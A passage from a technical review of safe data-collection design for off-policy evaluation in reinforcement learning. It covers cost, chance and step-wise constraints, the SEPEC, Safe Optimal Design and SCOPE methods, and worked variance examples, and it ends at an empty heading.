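| Fixed ceiling on expected cost | None | Average | Every episode, or only for the final policy |
| Reward floor for every reward function | Baseline | Average | Every trial |
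| Running safety value | Baseline | Average | Running total after every episode |

All five limit averages. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) conclude that no algorithm can guarantee that the rewards actually received never fall below a fixed fraction of the baseline's. Even the best policy can have an unlucky start, and the allowance needed for bad luck grows with the square root of the number of steps. They instead constrain the sum of the expected values of the policies that were run, as SaVeR does. Since the choice of policies depends on random data, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

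Many algorithms for safe reinforcement learning only aim for a safe policy at the end of training. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) points out that a standard family of methods can violate safety limits during training, and presents an algorithm whose policy satisfies them after every update, with a probability the user chooses. In policy evaluation, a guarantee about the final policy is of little use, because the evaluator discards the behavior policy once the data are collected. Timing matters for methods like SaVeR, which change the behavior policy as they learn, whereas a policy fixed in advance meets a limit on expected cost either in every episode or in none.

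### Is the target policy a safe reference?

Chen and colleagues compare the behavior policy's cost with the target policy's because the standard way to evaluate a target policy is to run it. An evaluator who was going to do that anyway adds no expected harm by running a behavior policy with ε = 0 instead.

This offers little protection if running the target policy is itself unacceptable. Wan and colleagues write that safety concerns typically rule out running the target policy directly, and Mukherjee and colleagues consider policies that were learned from logs and have never controlled a real system. Suppose a new cooling policy has an expected cost of 8 per day and the existing controller has an expected cost of 1. A limit relative to the new policy permits a cost of 8 even with ε = 0, while a limit relative to the existing controller with ε = 0.1 permits 1.1. The evaluator also has to estimate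 the new policy's expected cost before applying the first limit, because it isn't known in advance.

A baseline is the better reference for an untested policy, but one has to exist, and Mukherjee and colleagues assume that its safety value is known. Evaluation is also less accurate when the baseline behaves very differently from the target. With the 80–20 baseline and ε = 0.1, the behavior policy can take the second action at most 28% of the time. The lowest possible variance for the 50–50 target is then about 4.4, so it takes more than four trials to match the accuracy of one on-policy trial.

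### What expected cost leaves open

A policy that does 1 unit of damage in every episode has the same expected cost as one that does 1,000 units in one episode out of 1,000. The limits on expected cost therefore allow both policies or neither, even though the second has about a 10% chance of causing the large accident over 100 episodes.

A limit on expected damage can also allow many individual episodes to exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and going right, which does neither and ends the episode. If the expected damage can be at most c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) each time. For c = 5, a sixth of episodes have no damage, a third have more than 5 units, and about 13% have more than 10. If damage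 must never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right.

### Limits on the chance of harm

A chance constraint limits how often bad episodes happen. It has two common forms:

P(total cost of the episode ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

P(every state in the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The second can be derived from a limit on expected cost. Wachi and colleagues note that the chance of visiting any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below δ is enough. But it can be far stricter than necessary. If a cooling policy fails on one day in 100 and the building then stays too warm for all 288 steps, the chance of failure is 0.01, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 2.88.

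Working with the chance directly is harder because it depends on the whole episode and doesn't break down into a sum of costs. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, get around this by keeping track of how much of the cost limit remains. Leaving out discounting and rounding, let Fₜ(s, b) be the chance of exceeding the limit from state s with an allowance of b left. If the policy takes action a, then

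Fₜ(s, b) = Σ p(s′|s, a) Fₜ₊₁(s′, b − c(s, a))

After the last step, F is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise, so the usual backward calculation works again. Lu and Yi show that learning under chance constraints doesn't necessarily take more data than learning under limits on expected cost, even though chance constraints are harder to compute with. Their proof assumes that each action has few possible next states, that a planner can solve the resulting problem, and that the learner can sample any action in any state. The last assumption can hold in a simulator but not in a running plant.

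Lu and Yi test their method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the chance of exceeding a limit on overloads can be at most 15%. The comparison method limits expected cost tightly enough to guarantee this. The best policy under that tighter limit earns almost as much reward (4.455 instead of 4.464), but the comparison method needs much more data. Lu and Yi's method found the best policy in all 60 runs with 5,000 samples per state and action, while the comparison method couldn't certify any policy with 10,000.

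In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues extend the 2025 algorithm to chance constraints. With high probability, any violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias of the estimates and on how many episodes each update uses. They trained controllers in simulation, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the theory's assumptions.

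Chance constraints limit the probability of failure, but *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller may fail on purpose as often as the limit allows, because failing can take less energy than succeeding. In the paper's simulation, a delivery robot has to reach its destination at least 60% of the time while using little energy. The standard solution gives up early on some trips and takes a long, safe route on the others. Schmid and colleagues instead minimize energy use over the successful trips only, which lowers the average for those trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

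A variance-minimizing behavior policy could use up its permitted failures in the same way if failed episodes were informative. Schmid and colleagues' remedy would not work here, because the target policy's failures count toward its value, so leaving them out would bias the estimate.

### Limits on every step

Step-wise constraints are stricter in a different way, because a low cost at one step can't make up for a high cost at another. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) call an action safe if its expected cost is at most a threshold τ and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. Working backward from the last step identifies all the safe actions. The second condition rules out actions that meet the threshold themselves but can lead to a state with no safe action.

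Zuo and colleagues' algorithm is not given the costs or transition probabilities in advance, so it takes some unsafe actions while learning. The total excess over the safety threshold grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of episodes. The threshold applies to an action's expected cost, so the actual cost at a given step can still exceed it.

Limits of this kind can conflict with the coverage that policy evaluation needs. If τ = 1.5 in the example with costs of 1 and 2, the second action is forbidden, and importance sampling can no longer give an unbiased estimate. Whenever the target policy takes a forbidden action that affects its value, the evaluator has to relax the limit, accept bias or get the missing information elsewhere.

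A chance constraint avoids this problem by letting the behavior policy take the dangerous action occasionally, but it may not reduce the total harm. In the earlier example, where the target policy takes a damaging action on 1% of trials, on-policy evaluation leads to about one damaging trial on average by the time the variance falls to 1. The expected number is still about one if the behavior policy takes the damaging action 2% of the time, which requires 47 trials to reach the same variance, or 0.05% of the time, which requires about 2,000.

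## How is safe data collection designed for one-step decisions?

A website that shows each visitor one song or advertisement makes one-step decisions. It picks an action, records whether it worked, and moves on to the next visitor. Researchers call this a bandit problem, or a contextual bandit problem if the choice can depend on information about the visitor, called the context. Because no action affects a later state, the evaluator can often calculate the best safe behavior policy exactly.

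*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes a simpler method that is common in industry, called a mixture policy. To keep at least 95% of the usual reward, a company uses the baseline for 95% of visitors and picks actions at random for the other 5%. This is safe as long as rewards are never negative, but Zhu and Kveton point out that companies rarely ask whether it produces good data.

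### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Companies usually want to know whether a new policy beats the existing one, so Wan and colleagues estimate the difference J(π) − J(π₀). Their method, SEPEC (Safe Exploration for Policy Evaluation and Comparison), fixes the behavior policy before the trials start, so the company doesn't need a system that updates the policy in real time.

Write Δ(a) = π(a) − π₀(a). If μ takes action a and earns reward R, the trial's estimate of the difference is Δ(a)R/μ(a). Its variance is

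Σ Δ(a)² (r(a)² + σ(a)²) / μ(a) − (J(π) − J(π₀))²

where r(a) is the action's average reward and σ(a)² is the variance of its reward. The second term doesn't depend on μ. The sum does, but it also contains rewards and variances that the evaluator doesn't know. SEPEC assumes only that every r(a) lies between 0 and 1 and that every σ(a)² is below some common limit, and it replaces r(a)² + σ(a)² with the same upper bound for every action. That bound is then a constant factor, which leaves the surrogate objective:

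minimize Σ Δ(a)² / μ(a)

Without a safety limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives μ(a) ∝ |Δ(a)|. Actions that both policies take with equal probability get no trials, because their rewards cancel out in the difference.

The safety limit is the floor from the previous section, μ(a) ≥ (1 − ε)π₀(a) for every action. Every action needs this floor because it might be the only one that earns any reward.

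Wan and colleagues give an example with three actions, a baseline of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and a target of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). With ε = 0.2, the floors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40.

| Behavior policy | Chances of the three actions | Surrogate objective | Meets the floors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) | 1.13 | No |
| 20% target, 80% baseline | (0.34, 0.16, 0.50) | 0.83 | Yes |
| 50% target, 50% baseline | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.72 | No |
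| Safe optimum | (0.32, 0.28, 0.40) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Equal chances | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.54 | No |
| Optimum without the safety limit | (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 0.36 | No |

The floors take up 80% of the trials. The third action has no effect on the difference, and the second has a much lower floor than the first, so the remaining 20% all goes to the second action. In general, the safe optimum is

μ(a) = max{(1 − ε)π₀(a), c|Δ(a)|}

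with c chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, c is about 0.93.

Wan and colleagues describe mixtures as a small class of policies and say that SEPEC searches a larger one. But when the evaluator has no earlier data, every policy that meets the floors is a mixture. Subtracting (1 − ε)π₀ from μ leaves non-negative numbers that add up to ε, and dividing them by ε gives a policy b, so

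μ = (1 − ε)π₀ + εb

In the example, b always takes the second action. The improvement from 0.83 to 0.60 therefore comes entirely from choosing a better policy for the 20% of trials set aside for exploration. A company that already runs a mixture can get the same improvement by replacing only its exploration policy.

### What can a design promise without knowing the rewards?

Wan and colleagues prove that no behavior policy is best for every possible set of rewards. Suppose that in the example only the first action earns a reward, which is always 1. The variance of one trial is then 0.191 for the safe optimum and 0.175 for the usual mixture. If only the second action earns 1, the variances are 0.23 and 0.47. The safe optimum is therefore slightly less accurate than the mixture in the first case but much more accurate in the second.

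SEPEC is optimal in the sense that its design has the lowest worst-case variance among all policies that meet the safety limit. The worst case occurs when every action has an average reward of 1 and the most noise allowed. Every term in the sum is then as large as it can be, and the two policies have equal values, so nothing is subtracted. The design also has the lowest average variance over any distribution of possible problems in which the mean and variance of r(a) and the mean of σ(a)² are the same for every action. An evaluator who has reason to expect higher or noisier rewards from some actions than from others can do better.

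Lower variance also makes it easier to detect that a new policy is better. In a standard one-sided test, the new policy counts as better if the estimated difference is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, which limits false alarms to 5%. The test's power, or its chance of detecting a real improvement, depends on the size of the improvement relative to the standard error. Suppose the improvement is small, the average squared reward is the same for every action, and the usual mixture gives 80% power. With the same number of trials, the safe optimum would give about 90% power, and the optimum without the safety limit about 98%.

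SEPEC can also evaluate a single policy, by putting π(a) in place of Δ(a). Without a safety limit, the surrogate objective is then smallest at μ = π, so an evaluator who knows nothing about the rewards should simply run the target policy. For an evaluator who does know them, the paper prints the earlier one-decision formula without its square root, as π(a)(r(a)² + σ(a)²). The correct form is

μ(a) ∝ π(a) √(r(a)² + σ(a)²)

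For a 50–50 target with fixed rewards of 1 and 3, the printed formula gives (0.1, 0.9), which is no more accurate than on-policy evaluation. SEPEC's designs don't use this formula, so the error doesn't affect them.

### Loosening the floors with earlier data

To loosen the floors with earlier data, the evaluator constructs a confidence region, a set of reward values that contains the true ones with high probability, such as 95%. The safety limit then becomes

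Σ (μ(a) − (1 − ε)π₀(a)) r(a) ≥ 0 for every r in the confidence region

This is an infinite list of conditions, one for each possible r. Wan and colleagues handle it with a cutting-plane method, which adds conditions only as they are needed:

1. Find the best behavior policy under the conditions listed so far.
2. Find the rewards in the region for which this policy falls furthest short.
3. If it does fall short, add the condition for those rewards to the list and repeat.

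In the three-action example, suppose the earlier data place every average reward between 0.3 and 0.6. With no conditions listed, the method first proposes (0.5, 0.5, 0). This policy does worst if the first two actions earn 0.3 and the third earns 0.6. It would then earn 0.30, below the limit of 0.36, which is 80% of the baseline's 0.45. The method adds the condition that the behavior policy must meet the limit for these rewards. This requires taking the third action at least 20% of the time, so the next proposal is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). That policy satisfies the limit everywhere in the region, so the method stops. The surrogate objective has fallen from 0.60 to 0.45, and the third action's probability is half its previous minimum.

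With the kind of interval Wan and colleagues describe, this much precision at 95% confidence requires about 107 observations of each action. The baseline chooses the second action only 10% of the time, so observing it that often takes over 1,000 logged trials. The guarantee is also weaker, because the safety limit now holds only if the region contains the true rewards.

Data loosen the limit more when the baseline is poor. Zhu and Kveton give an example with two actions, a baseline that takes them 20% and 80% of the time, and ε = 0.1. Without data, the first action's share can be at most 28%. If the data indicate rewards of about 1 and 2, it can rise to 33%. If they indicate 2 and 1, the baseline mostly takes the worse action, and the evaluator can safely split the trials evenly.

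Without earlier data, the evaluator solves the problem separately for each context. Earlier data allow the behavior policy to earn less in some contexts and make up for it in others, but the evaluator then has to know how often each context occurs.

### When actions share features

If a website has thousands of songs, even a good design can give each one only a few trials. A linear model helps by assuming that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with the same unknown weights for every action. Trials of one song then also provide information about similar songs. Wan and colleagues fit the weights by least squares and use them to calculate both policies' values. For n new trials, the variance of the estimated difference is approximately

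σ² dᵀ (n Σ μ(a) x(a)x(a)ᵀ + M₀)⁻¹ d

Here x(a) is the feature vector of action a, and d is the difference between the average feature vectors of the two policies. M₀ is the sum of xxᵀ over the earlier trials, so the design collects less data on combinations of features that those trials already cover. Earlier data therefore affect which new trials are most useful, whereas with importance sampling they only loosen the safety limit. The approximation becomes exact as n grows, but Wan and colleagues leave the analysis of small samples to future work.

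A linear model can also replace coverage. Suppose that a dangerous action has the features (1, 1), and two harmless actions have (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the model, the dangerous action's expected reward is the sum of the other two, so the evaluator can estimate it without ever taking the action. Splitting n trials equally between the harmless actions gives a variance of 4σ²/n, compared with σ²/n for n trials of the dangerous one. The evaluator therefore needs four times as many trials to reach the same variance, but none of them does harm. However, if the dangerous action has some effect that the model leaves out, the estimate will be wrong, and the evaluator can't detect the error from trials of the harmless actions.

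### Preparing for every policy at once

SEPEC's data suit one comparison. Zhu and Kveton's method, Safe Optimal Design, is for a company that doesn't yet know which policies it will want to evaluate. It minimizes

g(μ) = max 1/μ(a), taken over all actions

which is the same as making the rarest action as common as possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, g(μ) is the largest value that any one trial's weighted reward can take, under any target policy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error after n trials is then at most g(μ)√(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

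With no information about rewards, the safety limit again sets a floor on each action's probability. Zhu and Kveton find the best design by "water-filling", which starts every action at its floor and gives the remaining probability to whichever action is currently least likely. Their example has a baseline of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and ε = 0.2, so the floors are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48. Raising the first action to 0.24 uses 0.16 of the remaining 0.20. Splitting the last 0.04 equally between the first two actions gives (0.26, 0.26, 0.48).

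Mixing the baseline with random exploration does worse than water-filling, even with as much exploration as the floors allow. Random exploration also takes the baseline's most likely action a third of the time, so the mixture can explore on up to 45% of trials without breaking a floor. The resulting action probabilities are (0.205, 0.315, 0.48). The error bound is proportional to g(μ)/√n, so the mixture needs about 61% more trials to match the water-filling bound.

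The same data can support a guarantee for all policies at once, because every policy is a weighted average of policies that always take the same action in a given context. In the example, with one context and 10,000 trials, the 95% error bound is 0.052 for a single policy chosen in advance and 0.060 for all policies. The bound for all policies grows with the square root of the number of contexts, so the guarantee is much weaker when there are many.

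Wan and colleagues argue that designing data collection to evaluate every policy wastes trials when the goal is to compare only two. In their example, however, SEPEC and Safe Optimal Design give the same design at ε = 0.2 and differ only when ε is above ⅓. At ε = 0.5, SEPEC gives the actions probabilities of (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), with a surrogate objective of 0.48, while Safe Optimal Design gives them equal probabilities, with an objective of 0.54. The designs would differ at a smaller ε if the two policies agreed on the baseline's rarest action, because Safe Optimal Design would use trials on that action and SEPEC would not.

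### Yes-or-no rewards

None of these designs uses guesses about the rewards to improve accuracy. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study what the evaluator can gain from such guesses when the reward is 1 for a success, such as a visitor playing the recommended song, and 0 otherwise. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so an action's average squared reward is simply its success probability, q(a). The best behavior policy for a single target is therefore

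μ(a) ∝ π(a) √q(a)

Suppose that two songs have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target policy recommends them 10% and 90% of the time. The formula sets their probabilities during data collection to 25% and 75%. The variance of the estimate from one trial falls from 0.148 to 0.112, and the average reward during data collection rises from 0.18 to 0.30.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this design always earns at least as much as the target policy. Let Y be √q(a) for an action drawn from π. The target's average reward is E[Y²]. Under the design, each action's probability is multiplied by Y/E[Y], so the average reward becomes E[Y³]/E[Y]. The difference is

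E[Y³]/E[Y] − E[Y²] = Cov(Y, Y²)/E[Y]

The covariance can't be negative. If Y′ is a second, independent draw from the same distribution, then

Cov(Y, Y²) = ½ E[(Y − Y′)(Y² − Y′²)] = ½ E[(Y − Y′)²(Y + Y′)] ≥ 0

because Y and Y′ are never negative. The design earns strictly more unless all the actions that the target takes have the same success probability. With contexts, the argument applies to each one separately.

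Whether this design is safer than the target depends on whether the evaluator records success or failure as 1. For the same two songs, a target that recommends them 90% and 10% of the time has a success rate of 0.82. If 1 means success, the design raises the success rate to 0.87. If 1 means failure, the same proof shows that the design produces more failures, and the success rate falls to 0.70. Both versions reduce the variance from 0.148 to 0.112, so an evaluator who looks only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

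The result also applies only to comparisons with the target. The design for the 10–90 target earns 0.30, far below the 0.82 earned by a baseline that recommends the better song 90% of the time. The result can also fail when rewards aren't binary, because the design then favors actions with noisier rewards as well as those with higher average rewards. If one action always earns 3 and another averages 1 with a standard deviation of 4, the best behavior policy for a 50–50 target takes the worse action 58% of the time.

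Douglas and colleagues simulated a problem with 10,000 actions to show how much the behavior policy matters. The target policy chose among the ten best actions with equal probability. One behavior policy chose equally among all 10,000, and the other chose equally among the ten that looked best according to noisy estimates. They report that 1,000 observations from the second behavior policy gave as accurate an estimate of the target policy's value as 100,000 from the first.

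Choosing uniformly among 10,000 actions is a weak baseline because it picks one of the target's ten actions only about once in 1,000 trials. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is usually 0, and a single success raises it to 1, while the true value is about 0.095. Running the target policy would be about 1,100 times as efficient. The second policy also lacks coverage whenever its noisy estimates miss one of the true top ten actions, and more data can't remove the resulting bias.

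### Uncertain targets and noisy guesses

Douglas and colleagues work out how the best design depends on what is known. The table applies their results to the two songs with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Where something is unknown, the design minimizes the worst-case variance.

| | Target unknown | Target known to be (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities unknown | Equal chances: (0.5, 0.5) | Run the target: (0.1, 0.9) |
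| Success probabilities known | q/(c + q²): (0.75, 0.25) | Proportional to π√q: (0.25, 0.75) |

In the bottom-left formula, c makes the probabilities add up to 1 and equals the worst-case variance. Here c is 0.39, compared with a worst-case variance of 0.99 for equal chances, so knowing the success probabilities helps a great deal even when the target could be anything. The resulting policy also recommends the better song more often.

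The evaluator often knows roughly which policies will need testing. If each possible target has a known probability, the design that minimizes the average error is a weighted version of the earlier formula for several candidate policies. It replaces π(a) with √E[π(a)²], where the average is over the possible targets. Squaring gives extra weight to actions that only some of the targets take often. For example, if the target is equally likely to be (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1), the average policy is (0.7, 0.3), but the design uses (0.67, 0.33) as the target.

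Success probabilities usually come from a prediction model, and its errors can make the design worse than simply running the target. Douglas and colleagues recommend shrinking each prediction toward the average prediction for that context:

shrunken prediction = (1 − w) × prediction + w × average prediction

The weight w is the share of the variation in the predictions that comes from error. The evaluator can estimate it from data the model wasn't trained on by dividing the covariance between predictions and outcomes by the variance of the predictions, then subtracting the result from 1. If the predictions are pure noise, w is 1 and the design becomes the target policy.

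Suppose a target policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and their predicted success probabilities are 0.32 and 0.08. On-policy evaluation has a variance of 0.16 whether these predictions are correct or both actions succeed with probability 0.2.

| | Predictions correct | Both actions succeed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Design from raw predictions | 0.140 | 0.185 |
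| Design with w = ½ | 0.146 | 0.165 |

Shrinking halfway keeps most of the benefit when the predictions are right and avoids most of the loss when they are wrong. The rule for w assumes normally distributed errors and success probabilities. In a simulation that violated this assumption, the shrunken design still had lower error and higher reward than on-policy evaluation at every noise level Douglas and colleagues tried.

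### When the ideal policy can't be deployed

A company's software may not allow it to set a separate probability for every action. Douglas and colleagues therefore test simpler policies with a single adjustable number. A top-k policy chooses equally among the k actions with the highest predictions. A softmax policy gives every action some chance, in proportion to the exponential of its scaled prediction. In a small-sample simulation with a target policy that chose among 200 actions, the best top-k policy had k = 181 and an MSE about one-fiftieth that of the best softmax policy.

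That top-k policy can't cover all of the target's 200 actions, so it accepts some bias in return for a much lower variance. Douglas and colleagues derive a condition under which including an action is sure to reduce the MSE. For a single context and n trials, it is

μ(a) > 1 / (q(a)(n + 1))

With 1,000 trials and a success probability of 10%, any action that μ takes more than about 1% of the time is worth including. Below that threshold, leaving the action out may or may not make the estimate more accurate. When it does and the action is dangerous, leaving it out serves both accuracy and safety, at least until the sample grows and the bias dominates the error.

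Some evaluators can't design a policy and can only choose how much data to collect from each existing one. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (Biswas and Zhu, 2026) gives each existing policy a price per observation and sets a total budget. At each step, among the policies whose price fits the remaining budget, the method samples the one that most reduces the largest variance among the target policies per unit of price. It weights each observation by the overall mix of policies, so the mix must provide coverage, but no single policy has to take every action.

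As the budget grows, the purchases approach the best possible mix, even though the method has to estimate the reward variances as it goes. In one of Biswas and Zhu's numerical studies, simpler rules with the same spending left the largest variance above the optimum, by 21% when all the observations came from the cheapest policy, 40% when the money was split equally among the policies, and 150% when each policy supplied the same number of observations. If the expected harm per observation replaced its price, the same method would limit the total harm of the evaluation, which a limit on each trial does not do.

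## How is safe data collection designed for sequences of decisions?

At a chiller plant, a setting chosen at nine in the morning changes the temperatures that the controller faces at noon. The evaluator therefore has to count costs and noise that arise hours after an action, and both also depend on what the behavior policy does in those hours. SCOPE, a method from Chen and colleagues, handles this by designing the behavior policy for the last step first and then working back to the start of the episode. When it reaches step t, it already has a policy for every later step, so it only has to solve a one-step problem in each state.

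### Summing up the later noise

The per-decision estimate from step t onward is Ĝₜ = ρₜ(r + Ĝₜ₊₁). SCOPE summarizes everything that matters for the estimate's variance in an extended reward, r̃ₜ(s, a). Like the earlier uₜ(s, a), it consists of q², the variance of the next state's value and the average later variance, but the later variance now assumes a behavior policy that meets the cost limit.

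The sum has a simple meaning. After action a in state s, the quantity r + Ĝₜ₊₁ has mean q, and the other two terms are its variance. So r̃ is its average square. (Despite its name, the extended reward is in squared units.) The variance of the estimate from state s is therefore

Vₜ(s; μ) = Σ π(a|s)² r̃ₜ(s, a) / μ(a|s) − vₜ(s)²

which is the one-decision formula with r̃ in place of the average squared reward.

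Expanding the square as before gives a backward recursion:

r̃ₜ(s, a) = 2r(s, a)qₜ(s, a) − r(s, a)² + Σ p(s′|s, a) Σ [π(a′|s′)² / μ(a′|s′)] r̃ₜ₊₁(s′, a′)

The first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over the actions a′ available there. At the last step, r̃ is r². ODI uses the same equation with π(a′|s′) in place of π(a′|s′)²/μ(a′|s′), because it designs each step as if the target policy chose all later actions.

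For example, suppose that an episode has two decisions, and the first has no reward or cost of its own. Action A leads to the state from the earlier example, where the two actions earn 1 and 3, and action B leads to a state where every action earns 2. The target policy always chooses evenly, so both branches are worth 2, but only A's is noisy. If the behavior policy in the noisy state takes the actions that earn 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65, then r̃ is about 4.18 for A and 4 for B, and the best probability of choosing A is 50.5%. If it followed the target policy there instead, r̃ would be 5 for A and the best probability would be 52.8%. A better behavior policy at the later step therefore reduces the noise that the design of the earlier step must account for.

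### One small problem in each state

SCOPE treats cost in the same backward way. Write qᶜₜ(s, a) for the expected cost of taking action a in state s and following the behavior policy from then on:

qᶜₜ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) vᶜₜ₊₁(s′; μ)

In each state, SCOPE then solves the following problem for the action probabilities μ(a|s):

minimize Σ π(a|s)² r̃ₜ(s, a) / μ(a|s)

subject to Σ μ(a|s) qᶜₜ(s, a) ≤ (1 + ε) vᶜₜ(s; π)

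The probabilities also have to be non-negative and add up to 1. Since the later policy is already set, r̃ and qᶜ are constants here. The objective is convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere, and the cost limit is linear. A standard solver can therefore find the best solution, whereas a gradient search like BPG can get stuck at one that is only locally best.

With known rewards, costs and transition probabilities, the whole procedure is:

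1. At the last step, set r̃ = r² and qᶜ = c, and solve the problem in each state.
2. Move back one step, and use the policy just found to calculate r̃ and qᶜ there.
3. Solve the problem in each state at this step, then repeat from step 2 until the start of the episode.
4. Run the finished policy for all n episodes, and average the per-decision estimates.

### The price of safety

The form of the solution comes from a Lagrangian, which turns limits into prices. Attach a multiplier η to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the cost limit. Setting the derivative with respect to μ(a) to zero gives

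−π(a)² r̃(a) / μ(a)² + η + λqᶜ(a) = 0

so for every action that the target policy takes and for which r̃ is positive,

μ(a) = π(a) √(r̃(a) / (η + λqᶜ(a)))

If the policy proportional to π√r̃ meets the cost limit, λ is zero and that policy is optimal. Otherwise λ is positive, and the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit. However many actions there are, a solver only has to find two numbers, one that makes the probabilities add up to 1 and one that brings the expected cost down to the limit.

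In that state, the multiplier λ measures how much the variance would fall per unit of extra expected cost if the limit were slightly looser. An action with a higher expected cost has a larger denominator in the formula, so it gets fewer trials than it would based on r̃ alone.

In the two-action example, the rewards are 1 and 3 and the costs are 1 and 2. The target policy chooses each action with equal probability, so its expected cost is 1.5. The last two columns show how the number of trials needed to match the accuracy of 100 on-policy trials changes, along with the total expected cost of those trials.

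| ε | Cost limit | μ | λ | Variance | Trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 8 | 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 1.575 | (0.425, 0.575) | 5.4 | 0.501 | 51 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | (0.35, 0.65) | 3.3 | 0.176 | 18 | 30 |
| 1/6 | 1.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |

With ε = 0, any extra trial of the second action would break the limit, and fewer trials of it would raise the variance. SCOPE therefore returns the target policy, which gives no reduction in variance. Even a small tolerance lowers the variance substantially. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 1.51 lowers it by about 0.08, and with ε = 0.1 it falls to 0.176.

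Zero tolerance is less restrictive when there are more actions. Putting μ = π into the formula gives r̃(a) = η + λqᶜ(a), so at ε = 0 the target policy is the best safe choice only if r̃ rises linearly with cost across all its actions, or is the same for all of them. With two actions, this is true whenever the more costly one has the larger r̃. With three or more, it would be a coincidence. For example, suppose a target policy chooses equally among three actions with rewards of 1, 4 and 1 and costs of 1, 2 and 3. Taking them with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 lowers the variance from 2 to 0. The expected cost stays at 2 because the extra trials of the middle action replace equal numbers of trials of the other two.

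Even an action that the target policy never takes can help. Suppose the two-action example also includes such an action, with zero cost, and ε is still 0. The best safe policy then takes the three actions about 28.6%, 60.7% and 10.7% of the time. Trials of the third action have an importance weight of zero, so they contribute nothing to the estimate directly, but their zero cost allows more trials of the informative second action within the cost limit. The variance falls from 1 to 0.58 at an expected cost of exactly 1.5.

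### Learning the inputs from incomplete logs

SCOPE needs the target policy's action values and expected costs, as well as r̃ and qᶜ for the behavior policy it is building. For a real plant, it has to learn all of these from logged data, and Chen and colleagues use fitted Q-evaluation for this. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced the method in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check from old data whether a new policy would respect several limits at once, such as keeping a simulated racing car in its lane.

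Fitted Q-evaluation turns the problem into a series of ordinary regressions. Le and colleagues' version starts with an arbitrary guess at the action values. For each logged step, it adds the recorded cost to the discounted guess for the next state, assuming the target policy picks the action there. It then fits a new function to these sums by least squares and repeats with that function as the guess. With a fixed horizon, one pass from the last step to the first is enough, because the last step needs no guess about the future and each earlier step can use the function fitted to the step after it.

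SCOPE needs four such functions. Each row of the table gives the number to compute from a logged step before fitting.

| What the evaluator learns | Number computed from each logged step |
|---|---|
| Target policy's action value, q | r + Σ π(a′\|s′) qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) |
| Target policy's expected cost after action a | c + the target's expected cost from s′ |
| Behavior policy's expected cost after action a, qᶜ | c + Σ μ(a′\|s′) qᶜₜ₊₁(s′, a′) |
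| Extended reward, r̃ | 2rq − r² + Σ [π(a′\|s′)²/μ(a′\|s′)] r̃ₜ₊₁(s′, a′) |

The last two rows involve μ, so the evaluator has to alternate between learning and design. It solves the previous part's problem at each next state in the logs, uses those solutions to fit r̃ and qᶜ one step earlier, and continues backward. Once the trials begin, the fitted functions supply the inputs for the plant's current state. The evaluator never has to list all the states, which would be impossible with the chiller plants' 50 sensor readings.

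SCOPE can use the same loose, incomplete logs as ODI, but the logs must also include a cost for each step. Many controllers record energy use, but the evaluator can't determine how often the building overheated from a log without temperatures.

The table contains no transition probabilities because the regression averages over the next states that followed similar states and actions in the logs. ODI also avoids these probabilities, but only by settling for one-step optimality. Without a cost limit, one could use the recursion for r̃ to learn Liu and colleagues' exact design from the same logs. However, errors in later steps now affect earlier ones through the ratio π²/μ, which is large wherever μ seldom takes an action that π takes often.

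The recursion also assumes that an action in a given state always earns the same reward. With noisy rewards, using the logged reward in 2rq − r² subtracts the variance of the reward when it should add it. For example, if an action at the last step has a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, its average squared reward is 5, but 2rq − r² averages −3 over the logs. Liu and colleagues fit functions that can only be positive, as r̃ should be, so the fitted value would end up close to zero and the behavior policy would hardly ever try one of the noisiest actions. Using r² + 2rvₜ₊₁(s′) in place of 2rq − r² removes this error, as long as the noise in the reward is unrelated to the next state.

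### Why the guarantees hold

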